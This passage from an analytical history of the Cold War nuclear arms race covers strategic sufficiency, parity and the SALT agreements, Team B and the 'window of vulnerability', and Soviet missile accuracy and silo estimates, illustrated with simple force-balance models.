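In June 1969 the administration secretly defined "sufficiency" in the National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969). The United States had to be confident it could deter an all-out surprise attack, give Moscow no incentive to strike first in a crisis, and have defences against small or accidental attacks. It also had to keep the Soviet Union from being able to inflict significantly more deaths and industrial damage than it would suffer.

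The requirement about deaths and damage is relative. Suppose the United States could kill 60 million Soviet citizens in retaliation, about as many as McNamara's standard required, while the Soviet Union could kill 100 million Americans. This would be enough under McNamara's standard, but under Nixon's criteria the United States would need more weapons or better protection for its own people, even if Soviet leaders were no more inclined to attack.

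Nixon defended the policy publicly in his 1971 report to Congress, excerpted in the University of Groningen's *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*. By then the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in ICBMs, according to Time's *Nixon's World*. Nixon defined sufficiency in a narrow military sense as enough force to deter an attack, and in a broader political sense as enough to keep anyone from coercing the United States or its allies.

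He conceded that small numerical leads had little military relevance. A large lead would be pointless to seek, because the other side would almost surely pay to restore the balance. But he cared how the two forces compared, because he did not want other governments to underestimate American resolve. He also wanted a force that Moscow could not reasonably see as preparation for a disarming attack. These aims could conflict, since weapons that reassured an ally might alarm the Soviet Union.

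### Why a ratio might matter

The economist Carl Kaysen argued in 1968 that a secure retaliatory force did the same job whether the United States had twice as many missiles and bombers as the Soviet Union, the same number, or fewer. In a 1972 study for the Pentagon, *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"*, Boylan, Brennan and Kahn quoted him and then explained why other strategists disagreed.

They imagined an extreme political crisis in which one side had a much larger force. If that side was the Soviet Union, its leader could claim to believe that the advantage would keep his country's losses bearable. Even if the claim was false and he knew it, the United States could still find itself at a disadvantage in the negotiations.

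The argument works only if American leaders doubt that their retaliation would destroy the Soviet Union, or that the Soviet leader knows it would. If they were certain of both, they could ignore his claim. Leaders in a crisis are seldom that certain, so the worry was reasonable. But they would most need confidence that their own weapons would survive and reach their targets, and they could have that without matching the Soviet total.

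Bundy took both positions within six years. In April 1964, as national security adviser, he wrote that presidents had refused to limit American strength to any absolute idea of what was enough, and that superiority had always been valuable for peace. In October 1969 he wrote that the arms race had been a political stalemate since the first deliverable hydrogen bombs, and would remain one even if one side moved much further ahead. The Soviet Union had been catching up in the meantime, which gave Americans a reason to value superiority less.

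Boylan and colleagues also had some evidence that Soviet leaders cared about the balance. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet official Anastas Mikoyan reportedly told ambassadors from allied countries that Moscow had put missiles in Cuba partly to change the power relation between socialism and capitalism. The story comes from an unpublished paper by a former Hungarian ambassador. The deployment also has a simpler explanation. Few Soviet missiles could reach the United States at the time, and those few were vulnerable, so Moscow may have wanted a believable threat of retaliation more than a better ratio.

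Washington also worried about numbers because of its allies. An American threat to avenge an attack on New York is easier to believe than a threat to risk New York to defend Hamburg. As the arms talks began in Helsinki in late 1969, an unnamed American official said that any agreement would shake "the image on which free world security has been built", according to an article in Georgia Historic Newspapers (1969). The article itself held that each side could crush the other even after a surprise attack, and that American leaders had long known this but felt compelled to talk of superiority.

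Wohlstetter shared the concern about allies but doubted that a ratio would help. In RAND's *Critique of a Brookings Agenda for the Nation on Military Strategy* (1968), he argued that American strategic forces had always provided most of Europe's protection against nuclear attack, and that allies who felt abandoned might build their own weapons. But he considered both "parity" and "superiority" too vague to determine the size of a force. He wanted planners to ask what particular American objectives required instead of matching megatons and missiles.

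Equality was also a sign of rank. A government can accept having a smaller force if nobody draws attention to it, but a treaty with unequal limits puts the difference in writing. *Delusions Threaten Real Politics*, a commentary from Moscow published in the Los Angeles Times in 1987, describes the Soviet Union as catching up at almost every stage of the arms race until it reached approximate parity at the beginning of the 1970s. Soviet leaders were unlikely to sign a treaty that gave up the parity they had worked so long to reach.

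### The unequal freeze of 1972

In May 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on missile launchers. The United States could keep 1,054 ICBM silos and the Soviet Union 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The base levels for submarine launch tubes were 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union. They could rise to 710 and 950 if each side dismantled an older launcher for each new tube.

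Adding silos and base-level submarine tubes gives 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones, or 1.38 Soviet launchers for each American one. The agreement did not limit bombers, in which the United States led, or the number of warheads on each missile.

*Special SALT BriefNotes* (May 1972) contains the main defence of these numbers. The United States had no plans for more land-based launchers, and its next missile submarine could not be ready before 1978, while Soviet yards were building eight or nine submarines a year. The notes therefore present the choice as accepting the existing Soviet lead or letting it grow. They also acknowledge that Moscow might not have intended to build more ICBMs anyway.

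According to a critique from the time, published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), such a defence compares the limits with a presumed future without an agreement and ignores the forces that existed when the talks began. Both comparisons concern relative numbers. Neither shows whether enough American weapons could survive a Soviet attack, which is what someone with an absolute rule would ask.

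Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat and a leading critic of the talks, wanted to prevent another unequal agreement. His amendment to the resolution approving the freeze asked the President to seek a treaty that would "not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior" to the Soviet limits. The administration supported the amendment, according to Opinion Archives' *The Aftermath of SALT*, and the resolution became law in September 1972.

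Krepon argues in Arms Control Wonk (2009) that Jackson chose wording that few senators could oppose. Jackson expected it to give American negotiators more leverage and himself a standard for criticising any agreement they reached. The word "intercontinental" also helped the American side, because it left out shorter-range American aircraft that could reach the Soviet Union from Europe.

James Schlesinger, who became Secretary of Defense in 1973, called his standard "essential equivalence". He wanted American and Soviet forces to be roughly equal overall, but he did not require equality in every category, because the two countries had built such different forces. He also wanted Moscow and third countries to see the forces as roughly equal. This made the standard hard to satisfy, since a force that met every military requirement could still fail if foreign governments thought it was second-best.

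### What to count

The two forces differed so much that each government could find measures on which it was behind. In the table below, the launcher figures come from the Arms Control Association and most of the rest from *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of the later arms talks. Throw-weight is the payload a missile can carry, which limits how many warheads of a given size it can hold.

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Side ahead |
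|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 | Soviet Union |
| First ICBM with MIRVs | 1970 | 1974 | United States |
| Submarine launch tubes, 1972 base level | 656 | 740 | Soviet Union |
| First submarine missile with MIRVs | 1971 | 1979 | United States |
| Total ICBM throw-weight, 1970s | Lower | Higher | Soviet Union |
| Share of strategic warheads on submarines, 1980 (American estimate) | 50% | 20% | United States |
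| Allies with nuclear forces aimed at the other side | Britain and France | None | United States |

Combining these measures into one score would require weighting them, and no weighting is neutral. An American who feared an attack on missile silos would emphasise throw-weight, because the Soviet Union could eventually convert it into more warheads. A Soviet planner could reply that submarines are harder to find than silos, so the American force was safer whatever the total payload. Both points are correct. In the model, Soviet throw-weight could increase k, the number of American weapons that each Soviet weapon could destroy, while putting warheads at sea kept k low for much of the American force.

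The two sides also disagreed about which weapons were strategic. Moscow wanted to count any American weapon that could reach Soviet territory, including aircraft at bases in Europe and on carriers. This definition excluded Soviet missiles that could destroy Paris or Bonn but not reach America. Washington wanted to count only intercontinental weapons, which excluded both its aircraft in Europe and the Soviet missiles aimed at its allies.

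British and French submarines raised a similar problem. In May 1972 the Soviet delegation declared that the United States and its allies could have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launch tubes, and that Moscow could add submarines if the allies built more than they already had or were building. Washington rejected the claim. The Soviet limit of 62 submarines looked generous compared with the American limit of 44, but less generous compared with the 50 that Moscow thought it faced.

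The Soviet formula for parity was "equality and equal security". It implied that a country with more enemies needed more weapons to be equally safe, and the Soviet Union had to consider Britain, France and China as well as the United States. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the United States had to protect allies overseas while the Soviet Union's allies were its neighbours, so Washington could also claim a special need. But a force large enough to match several rivals together is larger than any one rival's, so Washington would see superiority in a force that Moscow could describe as equal.

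At the start of the second round of talks, SALT II, the United States sought equal numbers of missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union asked to include American forces in Europe, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev reached a compromise at Vladivostok in November 1974 that allowed each side 2,400 strategic missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. The Soviet Union agreed not to count American aircraft in Europe or the British and French forces, and the United States gave up an equal limit on throw-weight.

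The treaty the two governments signed in 1979 kept ceilings at these levels but provided for a later reduction. Its preamble, included in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, used the Soviet phrase. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's film *The United States and SALT* (1979), critics said the treaty only appeared to be equal and did not meet the Jackson amendment's standard. The treaty's defenders pointed to the equal ceilings. Both camps could use the amendment as a test because it did not specify which kind of equality mattered.

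### The Tula speech

In a speech in Tula in January 1977, two days before Jimmy Carter became President, Brezhnev dismissed as absurd the claim that the Soviet Union was going beyond what defence required and seeking superiority in order to strike first (Brezhnev, 1977, *Brezhnev Speech*). He said Soviet policy was to keep a defence potential "sufficient to deter anyone", which sounds like an absolute rule. He also urged Washington to complete the Vladivostok agreement before raising new questions. The next month, he warned Carter in a letter that progress would slow if the two sides did not value what they had already achieved (University of Maryland, 1977).

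Later testimony contradicts at least part of what Brezhnev said at Tula. Tsygichko, the General Staff's former modeller, wrote in 1991 that Soviet political leaders, supported by the commission that managed the arms industry, set out to gain superiority once they had reached parity in the early 1970s. He said Moscow officially adopted the concept of parity only after 1985. The missile tester Aleksei Kalashnikov told Hines that the Soviet Union eventually moved ahead in launcher numbers, silo protection, warhead yields and missile ranges.

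Brezhnev may still have been telling part of the truth when he denied seeking superiority in order to launch a first strike. Hines concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority mainly for their general security and their influence abroad, because they thought the nuclear relationship was stable only when one side was clearly ahead.

Tsygichko left the army in 1977, so he did not see the later changes in doctrine from inside the General Staff. Hines found that the arms industry's need for steady production drove much of the growth in weapon numbers, so a wish for superiority does not explain all of the Soviet build-up. One missile officer recalled 12 ICBM programmes running at the same time. With factories producing steadily, the force could have grown even if Brezhnev had sincerely accepted parity.

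American officials disagreed, at the time and afterwards, about whether Soviet leaders accepted parity. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, thought they accepted it because more weapons did not necessarily make them stronger. Schlesinger thought they were going beyond it. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, believed Soviet leaders thought one side or the other was always ahead or moving ahead, which is close to what Danilevich later described.

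Washington also wanted more than equality. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, recent historians of SALT argue that the United States used the talks to limit the number of Soviet weapons while remaining free to extend its own lead in technology. American and Soviet negotiators both spoke of equality mainly where their own side was behind.

### The model with a relative rule

In the two-sided model, suppose that A still wants 100 weapons to survive a first strike, and that each of B's weapons can destroy half of one of A's (T = 100, k = 0.5). B no longer asks how many of its weapons would survive. It simply builds r times as many as A:

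xA = T + k·xB

xB = r·xA

Putting the second equation into the first gives xA = T ÷ (1 − k·r). If B wants equality (r = 1), both sides stop at 200, just as they did when both had absolute rules, so A could not learn B's rule by counting B's weapons. A would learn more by watching how B reacts. If A added 100 weapons for some other reason, B would add 50 under the absolute rule and 100 under the equality rule.

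If B wants 1.5 times as many weapons as A (r = 1.5), A needs 400 and B builds 600. B could want this without being aggressive. A Soviet government that tried to match the United States and its allies combined, and assumed the allies had half as many weapons as the United States, would use the same ratio and call it equal security.

An American planner who expected B to follow an absolute rule would build 200 weapons and consider that enough. B would then build 300, which could destroy 150 of A's weapons and leave only 50, half the retaliatory force the planner wanted.

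At r = 2 the buildup never stops. If A starts with 100 weapons, B builds up to 200. A then needs 200, so B builds up to 400, and A needs 300. Each round adds 100 to A's requirement and 200 to B's. The forces settle only if k·r is less than 1, so the outcome depends on vulnerability as well as ambition. If stronger silos reduced k to 0.2, the forces would settle at about 167 for A and 333 for B, even with r = 2.

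Both sides can also race when each wants only equality. Suppose A and B have 200 weapons each, but each counts one of the other's weapons as worth 1.2 of its own. A might do so because B's missiles are heavier, and B because A has armed allies. A builds up to 240 to feel equal, B then builds up to 288, and A then needs about 346. Under these counting rules, no pair of forces would seem equal to both sides.

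Parity nevertheless had a practical advantage that the model leaves out. Governments can count each other's silos by satellite, but they cannot observe each other's deterrence thresholds. An equal number is also easier to justify to the public at home than any other number, so parity gives both sides a visible point at which to stop building. According to Boylan and colleagues, supporters of assured destruction similarly argued that agreements become possible once neither side is at a disadvantage.

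The fate of SALT II partly supports them. The United States never ratified the treaty, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Both governments still said they would respect its limits, and Washington did not abandon that commitment until 1986, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. A limit of 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones would probably not have lasted as long without ratification, given the reaction to those numbers in 1972.

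But equality could limit only what both sides counted, and the limit could be high. The ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers was six times the 400 weapons that McNamara had thought could destroy the Soviet Union as a society, even without counting the extra warheads on missiles that carried several. The economist Thomas Schelling, an early theorist of arms control, recognised that freezing launchers in 1972 while leaving MIRVs unrestricted was destabilising, because each side could aim more warheads at a fixed number of targets.

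Suppose A and B agree to stop at 200 missiles each, and both then put three warheads on every missile. If each missile can now destroy an average of 0.9 enemy missiles, up from 0.5, a first strike leaves the victim with 20 missiles and 60 warheads. That is fewer than the 100 weapons each side wanted to have left, even though both have kept to the limit.

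## 1974–1985: How each side misread the other's missiles

While SALT limited the number of launchers, the Soviet Union added warheads by fitting its missiles with MIRVs. From 1974 it deployed new ICBMs, including the SS-17 with four warheads, the SS-19 with six and the SS-18 with usually eight. By 1979 it had almost 500 of these missiles, and its ICBMs carried more than 3,000 warheads, compared with about 2,200 on American ICBMs in the mid-1970s.

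American analysts counted Soviet missiles fairly accurately, but they could not work out from the count what the missiles were for. A government needs many warheads if it plans to destroy its rival's silos, but also if it expects to lose most of its missiles in a first strike and wants the rest to do enough damage in return. To tell these purposes apart, analysts needed to know how accurate the warheads were and how well Soviet silos could withstand an attack, and they misjudged both.

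### Team B

In 1976 the Director of Central Intelligence gave a group of outside specialists access to secret data on Soviet forces and asked them for a competing estimate of Soviet strategy. Richard Pipes led the group, which became known as Team B. Hines notes that its report acknowledged its members' reputation for taking "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

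Team B accused the intelligence agencies of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders shared American ideas about deterrence. It said this was perhaps the most serious single reason the agencies misunderstood Soviet aims. Team B thought Soviet leaders wanted as much superiority as they could get, and saw nuclear weapons as a means of coercion that they would use or withhold as circumstances required.

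The agencies' own estimates moved in the same direction. In January 1977 they observed that the Soviet programme had not slowed after Moscow gained a secure deterrent and rough equality with the United States, and they expected it to keep growing. In early 1978, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), they concluded that Moscow aimed to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". In late 1976, however, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau had argued that Moscow was mainly trying not to fall behind.

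Soviet testimony later supported Team B's view that the Soviet Union wanted superiority, and Hines accepts its observation that Soviet officers did not treat deterring a war and preparing to fight one as alternatives. But Team B took the wish for superiority as evidence that the Soviets planned to win a nuclear war, and the best-informed Soviet officers thought winning one was impossible.

Hines also criticizes the methods of American analysts who shared Team B's outlook. Some quoted Soviet statements from the 1950s and 1960s as evidence of Soviet doctrine in the 1980s. Others translated *voina*, the ordinary Russian word for war, as "war-fighting", a term Soviet writers did not use.

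Hines thinks these analysts were also mirror-imaging, because they attributed to Moscow the strategy they wanted Washington to adopt. A senior American strategist who had worked on the estimates admitted to him that frustration with Washington's reliance on deterrence had made him and others more eager to portray the Soviets as ready to fight. If the strategist knew this at the time, he was exaggerating rather than mirror-imaging. Hines's account of the analysts' motives calls for some caution, because he does not name the strategist and had argued against these analysts inside the government.

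### The window of vulnerability

Many Americans believed that a Soviet first strike would be able to destroy nearly all American ICBMs during part of the 1980s, a period they called the "window of vulnerability." They expected the window to open early in the decade, when Moscow would have enough accurate warheads, and to close in the mid-to-late 1980s, when the United States would have new missiles.

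The argument began with a comparison of what each side would have left after a first strike. In 1976 Paul Nitze, a former defence official and arms negotiator, compared the missile payload that each country would still have. By the end of the decade, a common claim was that Moscow could destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs by firing only 210 of its own 1,400. If each of those 210 missiles carried ten warheads, as the improved SS-18 did, Moscow could aim about two warheads at each American silo.

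After such an attack, the argument went, the United States would have lost the only weapons it could use against Soviet silos. Its bombers and submarines could still destroy Soviet cities, but Moscow could then use its remaining missiles to destroy American cities. The President might therefore choose not to retaliate. Soviet leaders who expected this could take greater risks elsewhere without launching the attack.

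However, American agencies estimated in 1980 that the bombers, the submarines and the few surviving ICBMs could destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy's value. McNamara had asked for 50 per cent of industry, so the United States would still have had enough force by his standard. The argument therefore depended on doubts about whether a President would use that force, and better estimates of Soviet missile accuracy could not settle those doubts. A Soviet leader who relied on American restraint would also have had to assume that the President would treat some 2,000 nuclear explosions on American soil as a limited attack.

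In 1983 the Scowcroft Commission, a presidential panel on strategic forces, reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended putting the new MX missile, an accurate ICBM with multiple warheads, in existing Minuteman silos, even though the vulnerability of those silos had been one of the main arguments for building the MX.

### How accurate were the Soviet missiles?

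When the first Soviet missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) appeared, American agencies agreed that their CEP, the radius around the target within which half the warheads would land, was no better than about 470 metres. The agencies expected the next generation, due in the early 1980s, to reach about 280 metres. Team B thought the agencies were underrating Soviet accuracy. After 1976 the official figure for the missiles already deployed fell to about 400 metres.

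The more important error followed in October 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of all three missiles. American analysts apparently mistook these for the next generation, arriving several years early, and estimated their CEP at 220–280 metres. Soviet engineers had mainly improved the guidance and the stage that releases the warheads, and had left the missile bodies almost unchanged.

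Podvig checked these estimates against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's leadership on the arms industry. The papers contain copies of official documents and notes Kataev took at the time. They give a CEP of 650–700 metres for the first missiles with MIRVs, so Team B had helped move the American estimate further from the truth. For the improved missiles they give 350–430 metres, and a plot of where individual warheads landed in tests of the improved SS-17 shows a CEP of about 400 metres.

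We can calculate how much this error mattered. If a warhead destroys any silo within a certain distance, its lethal radius, its chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at is

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, a warhead has a one-half chance of destroying its target, since half of the warheads land within the CEP. The chance changes quickly with accuracy because the formula squares the ratio of lethal radius to CEP. Suppose the lethal radius is 300 metres and the attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos.

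| CEP | Source of the figure | Silos left if every warhead works | Silos left if 85% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 m | Soviet papers, first SS-17 and SS-18 | 775 | 807 |
| 470 m | American estimate of the first missiles, 1974 | 568 | 625 |
| 400 m | American estimate of the first missiles after 1976; Soviet tests of the improved SS-17 | 458 | 526 |
| 250 m | Middle of the American range for the improved missiles | 136 | 215 |
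| 220 m | Soviet papers, most accurate silo missiles deployed from 1988 | 76 | 148 |

A 150-metre error in estimating the improved missiles' CEP changes the predicted loss from about half the silos to most of them.

The lethal radius of 300 metres is an assumption, but it is consistent with the official estimates. In 1981 American agencies judged that two Soviet warheads had a 75–80 per cent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo. With a CEP of 250 metres and 85 per cent reliability, that estimate implies a lethal radius of 283–308 metres.

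Podvig made a fuller calculation, using the actual mix of Soviet missiles in each year. He found that by 1991 the Soviet Union's ability to destroy silos had barely reached the level American agencies had reported about ten years earlier. The agencies had begun to correct themselves by then. In 1985 they raised their estimate of the SS-19's CEP (the radius within which half its warheads would be expected to land) from about 220 metres to about 390.

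Podvig's result has two limitations. The test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, while a missile fired at the United States would have flown 8,000–9,000, and he lacked the data to adjust for this. The warheads would probably have been less accurate at the longer range, which strengthens his case. His case is weaker, though, because simple models like his tend to understate what an attacker can do, as he acknowledges.

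Podvig's result depends most on how strong the American silos were. He assumes they could withstand a blast pressure of 1,500 pounds per square inch (psi), but Kataev told Hines that Minuteman silos of the late 1960s could withstand only 284 psi. By the common approximation that the lethal radius varies with the inverse cube root of the silo's strength, 284 psi implies a radius of about 520 metres. Two warheads per silo with a CEP of 400 metres would then leave fewer than 100 of the 1,000 silos intact. Kataev's figure is Soviet and describes silos from an earlier decade, so it does not refute Podvig, but his conclusion needs good data on American silos as well as on Soviet missiles.

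American analysts also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos. Later researchers inferred from a NATO target list that planners assumed the silos could withstand blast pressures of 5,000 psi, and in some cases 15,000–25,000. According to Kataev's papers, the strongest silos could withstand 1,500 psi, and in 1979 about two-fifths of all Soviet silos could withstand no more than 150. In 1978 American agencies thought about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike. Podvig estimates that Moscow could have retaliated with about 300 in 1979, and with fewer afterwards as American missiles improved.

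Three hundred missiles were still a serious threat. More than 200 of them had MIRVs, so they carried at least 800 warheads, most with a yield of 0.4 megatons or more. By the formula Enthoven and Smith used, that is about 430 equivalent megatons, more than McNamara had thought necessary to destroy the Soviet Union as a society. But the missiles could do this damage only if the order to fire reached them.

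### The model with a wrong k

In the two-sided model, k is the average number of one side's weapons that each of the other side's weapons can destroy. By the figures above, each Soviet warhead could destroy an average of 0.27 silos at a CEP of 400 metres and 0.43 at 250 metres, so American analysts overestimated k by a factor of about 1.6.

Suppose that each weapon really destroys half a weapon, and B knows this, but A believes that B's weapons destroy 0.75 each. Both sides still want 100 weapons to survive:

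xA = 100 + 0.75·xB

xB = 100 + 0.5·xA

A builds 280 weapons and B builds 240. Each would have built 200 if A had judged correctly. A would keep 160 weapons after an attack, 60 more than it wanted. B has made no mistake, but it must build 40 extra weapons because A has built 80 extra.

Underestimating the share of weapons an attack would destroy is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the true share is 0.75 and both sides assume 0.5, each builds 200 weapons, and only 50 would survive an attack instead of the 100 it planned for. But if both sides guard against this by assuming 0.75 when the true share is 0.5, each builds 400 weapons, twice as many as it needs.

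MIRVs also raised a problem that better estimates could not have solved. A missile with ten warheads, two aimed at each of five silos, would destroy about 4.3 silos at a CEP of 250 metres and 2.7 at 400 metres. When one missile can destroy more than one silo, both sides cannot have enough surviving missiles, however many they put in silos. Americans were right to worry about relying on silos, even though they had the wrong figure for Soviet accuracy. They could reduce the danger by keeping warheads on submarines, which already carried about half of them by 1980.

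### How the American build-up looked from Moscow

Soviet planners had their own reasons to expect a first strike. Kataev told Hines that, by Soviet estimates, greater accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s. He also insisted that the Americans had been working on the MX since about 1963, many years before the programme actually got under way. He seems to have relied on intelligence reports that mentioned the letters "MX" in American research circles. If other Soviet officials believed this too, they would have thought Washington had been planning throughout the 1960s and 1970s to attack their silos.

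Much of the misunderstanding came from a technical choice. Soviet planners expected to attack silos with warheads that exploded on the ground, while American planners used a measure of effectiveness that favoured explosions in the air. Each side seems to have assumed that the other calculated as it did. By Soviet calculations, American silos were very vulnerable, and Soviet analysts supposed that the Americans knew this. That assumption reinforced the analysts' belief, based on satellite photographs, that the silos held first-strike weapons.

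The Americans similarly failed to realise how vulnerable Soviet planners thought their own silos were. When Moscow reduced the time it needed to launch its missiles, many Americans thought it was preparing for a preemptive strike. According to Hines, the main purpose was to be able to fire the missiles before an American attack could destroy them, which would make the threat of retaliation believable.

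Each side assumed that its rival calculated bomb damage the same way it did. This mirror-imaging alone was enough to make defensive preparations look like plans for an attack, even if neither side believed that its rival shared its values or aims.

Soviet fears grew in the early 1980s when American missiles arrived in Europe. The Pershing II, a ballistic missile, could destroy command posts deep inside the Soviet Union with very little warning. NATO saw it as a counter to the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that could strike all of Europe. The Soviet General Staff hoped the SS-20 would discourage NATO from using nuclear weapons first, so that Soviet conventional forces could win a war in Europe. So each alliance could describe its own missile as a deterrent.

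Soviet officials reacted similarly to Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), a targeting policy of the Carter administration. American officials believed that Soviet leaders cared most about their personal power, the Soviet state and control of Eastern Europe. They aimed weapons at all three and leaked the essence of the directive so that Soviet leaders would know what they stood to lose. Threatening what leaders value most is a better approach to the deterrence threshold than counting dead citizens. But Soviet officials read the directive as a plan to kill the leadership in a surprise attack, although Politburo members were far down the American target list.

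Translation added to the misunderstanding. Soviet translators rendered American "deterrence" as *ustrashenie*, which means frightening someone, but described Soviet policy as *sderzhivanie*, which means restraint. An American president's speech meant to reassure Moscow could therefore sound like a threat in Russian.

Soviet planners feared losing their leaders and communications in an attack, so they developed a system that Americans called the "Dead Hand". If the normal chain of command was cut off, the system was supposed to launch command missiles that would transmit the order to fire to the surviving ICBMs. Podvig reports that the command missile entered service in 1985. Witnesses disagree about whether the system could act without a human decision. Danilevich said that Moscow had rejected the automatic version as too dangerous and unreliable, but Burr and Savranskaya note that several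 others claimed it was deployed for use in a crisis.

Soviet planners kept quiet about the Dead Hand, a system for retaliating after the country's leaders were dead, although a threat of certain retaliation deters only an enemy who knows about it. According to Hines, they did so because Moscow wanted Washington to expect an immediate, massive response to any nuclear attack, and by announcing the system it would have admitted that it might not be able to respond that way.

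Soviet sources disagree about how close these fears brought Moscow to war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected, reported that Soviet intelligence had greatly heightened expectations of an American nuclear attack between 1980 and 1984. Marshal Akhromeev told Hines that Gordievsky's account of a crisis in 1983 was false and self-serving, and that war had not seemed imminent to the General Staff. Akhromeev had reason to defend his institution, but he also said he had deeply distrusted American intentions until he met the US Joint Chiefs in 1988. The KGB and the General Staff may simply have held different views.

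Soviet leaders were partly right about American capabilities. Hines thinks that American forces, with their accurate weapons and better communications, were far more ready to fight a nuclear war than Soviet forces. But he found that neither side wanted one. Soviet leaders, like Team B, had inferred their rival's intentions from its capabilities.

### Evidence about Soviet aims

The Soviet missile programme provides evidence of Moscow's intentions that does not depend on anyone's memory. Podvig found that much of the programme's spending went on making missiles usable after an attack. Engineers designed the new missiles so that crews could launch them two and a half to three minutes after a nuclear attack on their silo. They conducted six underground nuclear tests between 1977 and 1979, partly to find out whether the electronics would survive radiation, and then redesigned the guidance systems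 at considerable cost.

Moscow also spent heavily on mobile missiles, which are harder to find than silos, and on early-warning radars and satellites. A government confident of striking first would have had less use for these. But a cautious attacker would also want some protection against retaliation and some missiles in reserve, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Moscow's decision in 1980 to shelve a guided warhead is more revealing. Soviet engineers had tested the warhead in the late 1970s. It used radar to steer itself towards its target, which would have greatly improved accuracy. Podvig argues that a government seeking the ability to destroy American silos would hardly have shelved it. According to his own notes, however, work on a new guided warhead resumed in 1984, though Moscow never deployed it. In 1983 Moscow also decided to develop the missiles that later achieved a CEP of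 220 metres. The evidence that it was not seeking the ability to destroy silos is therefore stronger for the 1970s, when Americans first saw a Soviet bid for victory, than for the 1980s.

One piece of evidence also suggests that Moscow considered an attack on American silos. According to a chronology in Hines's thesis, Ustinov ordered the missile forces' research institute to model such an attack using missiles on unusually low paths, which would have reduced the warning time. The institute found that the attack would be ineffective. Military staffs study many operations their governments never intend to carry out. Still, Podvig's statement that nothing in the documents points to a first strike as an objective applies only to the documents he saw.

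### The arms industry's share

If Soviet leaders did not expect to win a nuclear war, the size of their arsenal needs another explanation, which Hines found mainly in the arms industry. Brezhnev's health declined badly in the mid-1970s, and Akhromeev later wrote that Brezhnev effectively stopped working in 1976. That year Ustinov, who had spent his career in the arms industry, became Defence Minister. One senior General Staff officer recalled the feeling that the military "had been taken over by the enemy."

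Ustinov took the department that ordered weapons out of the General Staff, which weakened the officers who would have to use them. Kataev told Hines that the director of a large missile factory once asked Ustinov to take a few dozen more missiles. Ustinov asked what the army would do with them, but took them after the director replied, "how will we feed the workers?"

Such decisions left the armed forces with more missiles than they could use. An analyst from the missile forces' main institute wrote that, according to studies from 1979, there were ten times as many missiles in storage as alert duty required. The surplus was probably mostly the result of an employment policy, but when American intelligence noticed it, some analysts concluded that Moscow was preparing to reload its silos during a long nuclear war. In its 1983 estimate, the intelligence community projected how many spare missiles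 there would be and what they were for.

Hines concludes that American restraint or expansion had very little effect on how many weapons the Soviets built, though he thinks American technology affected their quality. Moscow copied American MIRVs and cruise missiles, and even built a space shuttle because it mistakenly believed the American one was a military system. If Hines is right, the misjudgments described above could have caused a great deal of fear without much affecting how many missiles either side built.

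The documents partly support him. Around 1970, Soviet planners decided on 6,200–6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and intended to stay at that level for the rest of the decade. American agencies forecast in 1981–82 that the Soviet Union would have about 10,000 by 1988. The deployments in Podvig's table add up to roughly 6,300–6,500 for 1988, depending on whether a missile with three warheads that could not be aimed separately counts as one warhead or three. Moscow thus kept to its old plan through a large American build-up.

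However, a fixed ceiling is hard to reconcile with an industry that produced as much as it could. The industry may have filled warehouses with spare missiles while the plan limited how many went into silos. The MIRV programme also had a strategic purpose, to have more warheads survive an American attack, so the American threat influenced the plan even if later American decisions did not change it.

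The military also has a larger role in Hines's own evidence than in his conclusion. Grechko, Ustinov's predecessor, wanted large numbers of missiles for a preemptive strike and delayed spending on stronger silos. Hines attributes the size of the arsenal partly to Grechko. This gives some support to Andrew Marshall, who sponsored the interviews and doubted the industry explanation. Burr and Savranskaya add that Moscow relied on large land-based missiles partly because they were cheaper to make and Soviet geography made it difficult to deploy submarines.

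Hines's claim that Moscow would have kept building if Washington had stopped is harder to test, because Washington did not stop. His witnesses could describe what they and their colleagues wanted, but could only guess how the Politburo would have responded to American restraint.

His case is weaker still for American decisions. He says that the Defense Secretaries and national security advisers of the 1970s knew enough to disregard poor intelligence analysis, but that some of their successors in the 1980s did not. He also admits that exaggerated estimates helped to spur American weapons purchases, but he thinks better estimates would have led to much the same outcome, because the Soviet arsenal was large enough to justify a response whatever the Soviets intended it for. That may be true of a response in general, but it is less convincing for the MX, whose supporters had relied on specific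 claims about when Soviet warheads would be able to destroy American silos.

### Was it rational to compete?

In *The Revolution that Failed*, Brendan Green argues that American political leaders had sensible reasons to compete between 1969 and 1979. Because mutual vulnerability was fragile, each side had to keep improving its weapons just to preserve its ability to retaliate. A side that got ahead might also discourage crises, bargain from a stronger position, reassure its allies or force its rival to spend inefficiently.

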